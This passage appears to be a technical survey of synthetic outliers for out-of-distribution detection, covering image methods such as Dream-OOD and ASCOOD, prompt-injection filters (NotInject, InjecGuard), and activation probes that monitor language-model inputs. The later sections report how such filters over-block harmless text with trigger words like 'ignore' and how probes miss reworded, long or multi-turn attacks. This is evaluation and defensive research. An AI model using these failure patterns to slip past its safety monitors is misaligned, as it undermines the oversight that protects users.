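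BootOOD, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, creates outliers by mixing the features of two normal images from different classes. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the $C$ class means end up at the same distance $r$ from their common centre, spread evenly around it. The cosine between any two of them is then $-1/(C-1)$, so the midpoint between two classes lies at a distance of

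$$r\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{C-1}\right)}$$

from the centre. For ten classes this is $0.67r$, which means that an even mixture is already a third closer to the centre than a normal image.

BootOOD trains the network to bring these mixtures closer still, using an extra output that the detector doesn't need after training. The classifier's output layer learns only from normal data, which is meant to protect its accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe the results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 as competitive with OE. The method needs a network trained for long enough to show neural collapse. All its outliers lie between known classes, so none represents data that lies beyond them.

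### Images from a diffusion model

Nobody can look at an outlier that exists only as a list of feature values. A diffusion model can produce actual pictures, by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. But builders can't easily describe in words an image that lies just outside a class. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, avoid the need for a description by changing the numbers that represent the class name inside the prompt. Their method, Dream-OOD, has five steps:

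1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each training image point in the same direction as the generator's representation of its class name.
2. Find the training images with the most distant neighbours, which are likely to lie at the edge of the normal data.
3. Draw random points around each of them and keep the one farthest from the normal data.
4. Put this point into the prompt in place of the class name and generate a picture with Stable Diffusion.
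5. Train the classifier on these pictures with a loss like that of VOS.

Du and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 for each dataset. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Dream-OOD reached an average AUROC of 92.0%, compared with 89.5% for the energy score. ReAct, which needs no outliers for training, reached 91.6%.

The gain on CIFAR-100 was much larger, from 77.1% to 90.2%, but it varied by dataset. AUROC rose by 18.5 points on iSUN and only 3.9 on Places365. Both datasets consist largely of scenes, so content alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

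Dream-OOD also did better than simpler ways of using the same generator to make the same number of pictures. On ImageNet-100, adding random noise to the class names' representations gave 89.9%, and averaging two class names gave 90.8%, although many of the averaged prompts still produced normal-looking pictures. Prompts naming the other 900 ImageNet classes gave 87.8%, less than the energy score without outliers. Because the test sets were also the same, this comparison is good evidence for placing outliers near the normal data. Dream-OOD loses its advantage if the random step is too large, since the pictures then no longer resemble the normal classes.

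Dream-OOD's only inputs are the normal images and their class names, but its image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on about 5 billion captioned images from the web. These probably include most kinds of object in the test sets, so Dream-OOD still uses real outlier data indirectly. The results show that builders can avoid collecting and cleaning their own outlier dataset, but not that a detector can do as well without real images of objects outside the normal classes. Regmi notes that relying on such a generator is a limitation in highly novel settings, where what it learned may not apply.

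Gao and colleagues reduce the computation needed by using only Stable Diffusion's internal representation of each picture. On CIFAR-100, their method averaged 83.4%, compared with 83.7% for the nearest-neighbour score, which uses no outliers.

### Altering the class-defining parts of an image

ASCOOD needs no generator. It uses the classifier to find the pixels that matter most for the correct class, then changes them:

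1. Compute the gradient $G$ of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel.
2. If the background is misleading, set the small values of $G$ to zero so that only the most influential pixels change.
3. Add a large multiple of the gradient to the image, $x' = x + sG$.
4. Train the network to classify $x$ correctly and to give $x'$ a uniform prediction.

Suppose a linear classifier has two pixels and a logit of $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where $x_1$ belongs to the bird and $x_2$ to the water. The gradient is (2, 0.1). Adding it with $s = 1$ turns an image of (0.5, 0.5) into (2.5, 0.6), which changes the bird drastically but barely changes the water. The altered image is a hard outlier because the bird is gone but the classifier is more confident, with the logit rising from 1.05 to 5.06.

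Subtracting the gradient also destroys the bird, but it lowers the logit and produces an easier outlier. When the normal data were photographs of cars, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 91.9%, subtracting it gave 86.3%, and shuffling the important pixels gave 85.4%.

The extra computation is mainly a gradient for each image. The method can fail early in training, when the network hasn't yet learned which pixels define a class. An altered image may then still show a normal object, and the loss penalises the network for recognising it.

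Regmi also compared ASCOOD with Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100, following Dream-OOD's setup. ASCOOD averaged 94.0% on three far test sets, while Dream-OOD averaged 90.4%. Most of the difference came from Textures, where the scores were 94.4% and 84.8%. On SSB-Hard, a set of near outliers, ASCOOD's lead was only 0.6 points.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier make synthetic outliers harder to detect. They draw about 10,000 unusual images from a GAN trained only on the normal data, then use the fast gradient sign method to make a small adversarial change to each image's pixels that lowers its energy.

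The table shows the average AUROC of the energy score over eight test sets.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 81.8 |
| GAN images | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| GAN images with random noise | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| GAN images with adversarial changes | 96.8 | 93.7 |

Adding random noise to the GAN images achieved nearly all of the improvement that adversarial changes did on CIFAR-10, and about 70% of it on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets were pure noise, which may have favoured both kinds of alteration. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.5% to 74.8% with the adversarial changes.

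### Synthetic obstacles in street scenes

An object detector can miss an outlier entirely, because it learns to treat anything without a label as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, paint unusual objects into real street photographs and train the detector to find them. Their method is called SynOE-OD:

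1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street. The final list has 90 entries, including penguins, sofas and tyres.
2. Stable Diffusion paints one of them over a car or another normal object, or onto an empty stretch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, looks for the new object and draws a tight box around it.
4. If it finds nothing, the method discards the box. If the generator has merely painted another car, the method restores the original image and label.
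5. The detector learns to find these objects as one additional class.

The main training set had 10,702 photographs with 15,604 synthetic outliers. Ilyas and colleagues tested on real obstacles and measured average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms and more accurate boxes. The best versions reached 57.6% AP on the RoadObstacle test set and 29.4% on RoadAnomaly. The strongest earlier method, a text-guided detector trained without outliers, had reached 48.5% and 22.7%.

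VOS, trained on the same street photographs without the painted objects, found 2.9% of the obstacles in RoadObstacle, compared with 85.2% for SynOE-OD. VOS scores only the boxes that the detector proposes, so it can't recover an obstacle that the detector missed.

Ilyas and colleagues also changed one aspect of the synthetic data at a time. The table shows the AP before and after each change for a detector with a ResNet-50.

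| Change | RoadObstacle | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined boxes instead of tight ones | 46.9 → 1.3 | 29.3 → 1.9 |
| Only a quarter of the altered images | 48.7 → 46.4 | 32.2 → 29.9 |
| No object types that also occur in the tests | 48.7 → 47.2 | 32.0 → 30.5 |

Annotation quality mattered far more than the amount or content of the outliers. The last change removed 20 of the 90 object types. Removing 20 other types that don't occur in the tests lowered AP by 0.4 and 0.5 points, so seeing the test objects in training explains little of the result.

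The effect of the boxes is partly specific to this task, because AP counts a detection only if its box overlaps the object closely enough. A classifier of whole images has no boxes, but wrong labels can still harm it. When Stable Diffusion painted over 9,952 cars, 1,307 of the replacements were also cars. Restoring the originals raised the AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

As with Dream-OOD, real data enters indirectly through the generator. It also enters through the ResNet-50 detector, which had already been trained on COCO. COCO's labelled classes include animals such as sheep and dogs, and RoadAnomaly contains flocks of sheep.

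### Which comparisons with real outliers are fair

A fair comparison of real and synthetic outliers would use the same network, starting weights, loss and number of outliers for both, and test on sources used for neither. Several of these studies have no comparison with real outliers. The main results for Dream-OOD, HamOS and SynOE-OD include no training on real outliers, and the method that Botschen and colleagues label "outlier exposure" uses GAN images.

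Regmi provides the widest comparison. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and the networks and test sets match within each row.

| Normal data | MSP | OE | MixOE | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 89.8 |
| Cars | 87.1 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| Waterbirds | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.1 | 97.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 82.5 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
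| CIFAR-100 | 78.5 | 86.8 | 74.9 | 91.4 |

ASCOOD also rescales each image's features to a fixed length, which could account for some of its lead. Without this step, it still reached 88.7% on aircraft and 90.2% on cars, well above OE. The larger problem is the choice of real outliers, which were photographs of scenes for the aircraft and car classifiers and photographs of cars for Waterbirds. The comparison is fair to the methods, but it gives little evidence of how well real outliers chosen to suit the task would work.

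The aircraft, car, bird and face classifiers also started from networks trained on ImageNet, so their training had already included many real images of other things. The CIFAR networks were trained from scratch, so their results are the clearest evidence that a detector can do well without any outside images. However, the test sets in those two rows contained only far outliers, such as digits and textures. The CIFAR-100 figure also appears to come from the version that shuffles pixels, not the one that adds the gradient.

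Mukhoti and colleagues also matched the networks and test sets, but they used only narrow real datasets. Du and colleagues compared VOS with a broader collection of real outliers. On the PASCAL VOC task, they trained the same ResNet-50 detector with OE, using photographs from OpenImages after removing any overlap with the normal data. With COCO as the test set for both methods, OE reached an AUROC of 90.2% and VOS reached 88.7%. However, the methods use different losses, and VOS draws new outliers throughout training while OE samples from a fixed collection. The 1.5-point difference is also only slightly larger than the 1.2-point standard deviation of VOS's results over three runs.

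## Detectors for text and language-model inputs

A text detector reads a message as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Random tokens are the text counterpart of noise images and are very easy to detect. A language model gives each token a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it. With a list of 32,000 tokens, the average of $-\ln p$ over tokens drawn uniformly at random is at least $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ for any model, while ordinary prose usually averages below 4. Almost any detector setting separates the two after a few words, so random tokens are a poor basis for tuning, as noise images often are.

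Text also can't change by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. A token can only be replaced by another token, so methods that blend images or shift pixels have no direct equivalent for text.

A language model can write fluent examples of almost anything a detector's builders can describe. Language models can also help detect outliers in images. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to name classes that look like the normal ones, then give CLIP those names as outlier labels.

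### Outliers written to order

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) trained text detectors on outliers written by Llama 3 70B, an openly available language model. For near outliers, they put examples of the normal data in the prompt and asked for related text of a different kind. The normal data offers no useful examples for far outliers, so they had the model write a few samples from a description and used those to guide it in writing more. A filter removed repetitive, badly formed and unusually long or short texts.

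The detector was a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned to sort text into the normal task's two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic, and a third class for outliers. Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each pair of normal and outlier datasets. For comparison, they trained another on real outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers.

The normal data were either Civil Comments, a set of readers' comments from news sites, or the non-violent unethical behaviour part of BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers for safety research. The table shows the percentage of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of normal text.

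| Normal data | Outliers | Energy score | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems (far) | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | Python problems (far) | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (near) | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (near) | 84.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (far) | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| BeaverTails | Python problems (far) | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
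| BeaverTails | Sex, drugs and weapons (near) | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

Synthetic outliers matched real ones on all four far pairs, but real outliers did better on all four near pairs. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, some toxic and some harmless, so even the real outliers in that row are synthetic text. Many of the misses on ToxiGen would do little harm, because the detector still gave the correct toxic or non-toxic label to 111 of the 145 statements it mistook for normal comments.

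A ninth pair used a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Abbas and colleagues added a small classifier to flag coding and maths answers, which this reward model judged poorly. The classifier was right 94.8% of the time after training on synthetic outliers and 95.2% after training on real ones.

The perfect scores on far outliers are partly due to the prompts, which drew on knowledge of the test data. The prompt for Python problems specifies questions that suit entry-level programmers and cover programming fundamentals and the standard library, much like the paper's description of the test dataset. The maths prompt requires the final answer to follow the same marker as in the real dataset. These results show that a language model can imitate a known kind of outlier, which is easier than preparing for an unknown one.

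Another experiment tested detectors on kinds of outlier that were absent from their training data. When the training outliers were only ToxiGen-style statements, the detector trained on synthetic text had a miss rate on maths problems 41 percentage points higher than the detector trained on real ToxiGen. Adding synthetic maths problems to the training data almost eliminated the difference. It also reduced the miss rate on Python problems to zero, although neither detector had trained on any Python problems.

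### Harmless inputs that look like attacks

Many developers put a filter in front of a language model to catch attacks such as prompt injection, in which input text is written to override the model's instructions. Developers have examples of attacks, so the filter is closer to an ordinary two-class classifier than to a pure OOD detector. It still has to handle attacks and harmless messages unlike those in its training data.

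A filter can block harmless inputs that resemble attacks, just as a detector can accept hard outliers. For example, a filter might block a programmer's question "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" because the word "ignore" is common in prompt injections.

Suppose a filter trains on 1,000 obvious attacks and 1,000 ordinary chat messages, and the word "ignore" occurs in 600 of the attacks and 10 of the chat messages. Of the 610 training messages with this word, 98% are attacks. The filter can catch most of these attacks by reacting to the word alone, but it will then also block a programmer who uses the word harmlessly. A test on more messages from the same two sources would hardly reveal the problem, because only 1% of the chat messages contain "ignore".

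Adding another 600 attacks with the word would raise the share of attacks among messages containing it to 1,200 of 1,210. Adding 600 harmless messages with the word instead would lower that share to 600 of 1,210, or just under 50%. The word alone would then be almost useless for identifying attacks, and the filter would have to learn from the rest of the message.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test set for measuring this over-blocking. Li and Liu chose words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text, then had a language model and three human reviewers remove unsuitable ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and people checked the results. NotInject has 339 sentences, with 113 each containing one, two and three trigger words.

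The table shows the percentage of each kind of input that several filters classified correctly.

| Filter | NotInject | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a filter | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

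NotInject contains only harmless text, so a filter that never blocks anything would score 100%. The score therefore means little without the share of attacks the filter catches. PromptGuard blocked nearly every sentence in NotInject. LlamaGuard3 blocked almost none, but it also missed more than 70% of the attacks it was tested on.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own filter. After training a first version, they gave it every token in its vocabulary one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the filter flagged was a learned trigger. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the filter from scratch with the new texts included. They measured the percentage classified correctly at each stage:

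| Training data | NotInject | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| With 435 generated attacks in rarer formats | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| With 1,000 hard harmless texts as well | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

Adding the extra attacks helped the filter catch more attacks but also made it block more harmless texts, as in the worked example. The hard harmless texts made up only about 1% of the training data but raised the NotInject score by 23 points without reducing the share of attacks caught. Fine-tuning the existing filter on them, instead of retraining it, raised the score only to 68.1%. A general method for discouraging shortcuts scored nearly as high on NotInject, at 86.7%, but lowered the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

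Some of the 23-point gain probably comes from similarity between the training and test texts. The same language model wrote both, using the same prompt and one to three trigger words in each text. The four-point gain on ordinary harmless text is better evidence of a general improvement, because that text came from other sources.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests general safety filters on NotInject. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite blocked 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively.

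### Classifiers that read a model's activations

A separate filter has to process every message itself. A probe uses less compute because it is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the language model already handling the message.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, using training data written by GPT-4o. When asked directly for examples, GPT-4o relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so they had it first invent varied situations and then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

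The best probes had an average AUROC of over 91% on six outside datasets, which included medical records and chatbot conversations. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first stage that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes, although human checks largely supported the labels.

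The filtering didn't remove every trigger word. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency".

Probes can fail much more severely when the two classes come from different datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary instructions from one dataset and malicious questions from another. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from those datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests in two unseen collections, depending on the language model and the training data.

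Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of malicious questions with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original questions flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions for two of the datasets, the false alarms fell to 17% or less. So the probes had learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

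Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts to measure how much a detector's AUROC drops on datasets it wasn't trained on. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 91.2% when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

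Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy. Dataset recognition can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes didn't eliminate the drop.

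### Longer inputs

Google's language model Gemini can process prompts of about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks still work on inputs this long. They trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs.

The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages them:

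$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose each token of an attack scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. A 50-token attack in a 100-token prompt gives an average of 4.5, so the probe catches it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same attack gives an average of −0.99, and the probe misses it.

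A probe can instead average over ten-token windows and use the highest average, which is 10 in both prompts. But a long harmless prompt has many more windows that could cause a false alarm. If each window has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the false-alarm rate is about 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues compared these designs with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows the percentages of harmless prompts wrongly flagged and of attacks missed. Cybersecurity experts selected the hard harmless prompts, such as requests to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses.

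| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Attention within windows | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
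| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Training on long inputs nearly eliminated misses on long attacks, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. The window design did almost as well when trained only on short inputs. However, another probe, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens, flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

Changing the design didn't solve every problem. The window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

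Their results also show that ordinary traffic is a poor guide to over-blocking, since every classifier in the table flagged hard harmless prompts at least nine times as often as ordinary ones. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on hard harmless prompts, because real attacks are rare and most users never send anything that resembles one.

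### What real examples add to synthetic ones

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes trained on synthetic conversations with probes trained on the same number of real ones. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies or replies that follow the user's instructions, and were evaluated on 14 test sets in all. Four language models wrote the synthetic conversations from either a general prompt, which defined the concept to be detected, or a detailed one, which also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The real conversations came from the same sources as the test sets, but no conversation appeared in both.

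The table shows the average AUROC (%) with 170 training examples. The figures for synthetic data are averages over the four language models.

| Task | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 86.3 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Harmful replies | 88.5 | 88.5 | 94.8 |
| Following instructions | 66.6 | 74.9 | 93.2 |

For high-stakes situations, a good description of the test conversations made synthetic data nearly as useful as real data. For instruction following, real examples were 18 points better. The real examples came from the same sources as the test data, so this comparison measures the value of matching the source, not just of using real text. Some of those sources also contain machine-written text.

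More synthetic data would not always close the gap with real data. When the training set contained only the kind of conversation used in the test, probes typically achieved half of their eventual improvement with 7 to 11 synthetic examples. Their AUROC then levelled off at 84% to 96%, depending on the task, compared with 99% to 100% for probes trained on real examples.

The number of examples needed depended mainly on whether one kind of conversation could stand in for another. For high-stakes situations, a mixture of all the kinds taught the probe almost as quickly as examples of the tested kind alone. For instruction following, the probe needed about five times as many examples from the mixture. An unjustified refusal, for instance, taught it little about replies that contradict a document. Checkervarty gives a rule for estimating this multiplier:

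$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

Here $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The multiplier is 1 when transfer is perfect ($T = 1$) and $K$ when transfer is at chance ($T = 0.5$). With six kinds and $T = 0.59$, the rule predicts a multiplier of 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real data and on 8 of 13 with synthetic data.

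A few real examples can also improve a probe that has already been trained on synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned their high-stakes probes on examples from the same datasets as the tests, and 32 examples were enough for a clear improvement. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language model used as a classifier. Probes trained on both synthetic and real data outperformed those trained only on real examples, even with 256 real examples, though the advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew.

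Real examples can also improve synthetic data. When a language model wrote its own prompts after seeing samples from a test source, Checkervarty's probes improved by up to 23 points on that kind of conversation. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studies spam and honesty detection with only one to ten real examples of the target behaviour. Adding variants written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding too many variants made the probes worse.

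## How detection falls on new kinds of outlier and on shifted normal data

The generalisation gap is a detector's performance on the outlier sources used for calibration minus its performance on unseen ones. Fomin's probes for detecting attacks on language models lost 8 to 16.5 points of AUROC on datasets absent from training. Image detectors have the same weakness.

Detection also falls when the normal data changes. A detector calibrated on sharp daytime photographs may flag a blurred truck or a truck at night as an outlier, even though "truck" is one of the classifier's classes. Training on outliers can improve detection of outliers from unseen sources and still make these false alarms more common.

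### A test with three datasets

Builders can't measure the generalisation gap if their test outliers come from the same dataset as their training or tuning outliers. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure called OD-test, which adds a third dataset:

1. Train a model on the first dataset, which supplies the normal data.
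2. Use a second dataset as example outliers to fit the detector's threshold and any other parameters.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on new normal images and on outliers from a third dataset.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

Normal images and outliers count equally, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to 96-by-96-pixel photographs, and two kinds of random noise also served as outlier sets. The datasets formed 46 pairs of normal and outlier sets and 308 combinations of three datasets. These totals are consistent with four normal datasets having eight outlier sets each and two having seven, since $4 \times 8 \times 7 + 2 \times 7 \times 6 = 308$.

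The most direct detector was a network trained to distinguish the normal images from those in the second dataset. It was almost perfect on those two datasets but averaged 68% accuracy when the outliers came from a third. If it still accepted every normal image, it caught only 36% of the new outliers.

The other detectors also did poorly. ODIN, the best of them on larger photographs, averaged below 80% accuracy. Most detectors did much worse with CIFAR-100 as the normal data than with CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same image size and number of images. Shafaei and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-100.

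The detectors with the most freedom to fit the example outliers tended to lose the most performance on a third dataset. Suppose each image has two features, with normal images at (0, 0), example outliers at (5, 0) and new outliers at (0, 5). A direct classifier can separate the first two groups by flagging any image whose first feature is above 2.5, but it misses every new outlier. A less flexible detector, which can only choose a cutoff distance from the normal data, might flag everything more than 2.5 away and so catch both kinds of outlier.

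Having few parameters helps only if the detector's form suits the new outliers. A detector that only thresholds the first feature would also have a single parameter, but it would miss all the new outliers in this example.

The 68% figure is a pessimistic estimate for outlier exposure (OE). Each direct classifier learned from a single outlier dataset, which was pure noise in about a quarter of the combinations. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on a broad web collection instead and improved detection on many test sets from other sources. Shafaei and colleagues themselves recommend using the most varied outliers available.

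A detector's results on earlier datasets also don't reliably predict its results on new ones. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of normal and outlier datasets, and none was best on every pair. Without tuning on outliers, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs. With only a tenth of the normal training data, it did so on three. Tuning both detectors on outliers changed these counts to 11 and six, so the ranking still depended on the data.

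Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets to explain the disagreement. In the first, the outliers lie far from all normal data and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is therefore more confident about them than about normal points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the class boundary and to a few stray normal points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% on this dataset, while nearest-neighbour distance has only 32.5%.

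### Outlier exposure on larger tasks

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared OE on small and large image tasks, using the largest logit as the score. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, OE raised the average AUROC over six test sets from 94.4% to 98.6%.

Outlier Exposure (OE) helped less when the test outliers were classes held out of the normal dataset or taken from a similar one. Average AUROC over four such tests rose from 90.3% to 93.6%, but AUROC on the one using Tiny ImageNet fell from 81.3% to 80.2%.

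The larger tasks used a ResNet-50 and four datasets: ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft. In each, the test outliers were unfamiliar classes of the same general kind, such as new bird species, and were split into an easy and a hard group. The training outliers were either scenes from Places or photographs from YFCC-15M. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the two groups.

| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Average |
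|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.7 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| OE with Places | 79.0 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| OE with YFCC-15M | 76.0 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 74.2 |

(The averages here come from the paper's separate results. The paper itself prints 80.8 and 71.1 for the two OE rows, which don't match those results.)

OE with Places improved detection on ImageNet by 1.3 points, so OE can help even on a large task. In every other comparison, it did worse than standard training. The largest drop was 16 points, on aircraft with YFCC-15M.

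The paper's explanation is the distance between the training outliers and the test outliers. Its simplest measure of this is

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{1}{K N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(z_i, z_{ik})$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th of $N$ test outliers, $z_{ik}$ is that of its $k$-th nearest training outlier, and $d$ is the distance between them. AUROC fell as this distance grew, on both the small and the large tasks. A second measure, which compares the two datasets as whole distributions, gave the same pattern.

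The researchers also searched the normal images and training outliers together for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. These neighbours were training outliers on the small tasks but often normal images on the large ones. On the large tasks, then, the network had seen few training outliers that resembled the test images.

Besides distance, another cause may be overlap with the network's own classes. YFCC-15M is a general collection of 15 million photos, so it may contain many pictures of birds, cars and aircraft. Unless the researchers removed them, OE would have penalised the network for recognising its own classes. That would help to explain why YFCC-15M did worse than a set of scenes, despite its size and variety.

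### Features that work for one kind of outlier

Li and colleagues explain in more detail why a detector that works on one set of outliers may fail on another. They divide the errors of the Mahalanobis score into two main kinds. Some outliers, such as the dogs in their three-class test, have features that overlap with those of normal images. Other outliers differ from normal images in only a few features, and the many irrelevant features hide the difference.

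Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1 on normal images, and outliers are shifted by three standard deviations in one of them. The squared distance from the normal mean in that feature alone detects these outliers with an AUROC of 97%. Adding up the squared distances for all 512 features lowers the AUROC to about 58%, because random variation in the other 511 hides the shift. Someone who knew the outliers in advance could build a detector that uses only the useful feature, but it would do no better than chance on outliers that differ only in other features.

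Li and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the features of normal images and outliers together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. Across four ImageNet networks, this raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

For a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet pictures from unfamiliar classes, improved detection of that set but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing features with one real outlier dataset can therefore make a detector worse on other outliers.

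To measure the overlap between features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and the test outliers. Real detectors don't have access to the test outliers in advance, so they treat the classifier's error as the minimum for any feature-based method. Even with features from their largest network, pre-trained on 142 million images, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect.

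Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty have a related weakness, because normal images can be ambiguous too. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several known classes, and when Li and colleagues compared only these with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 60%.

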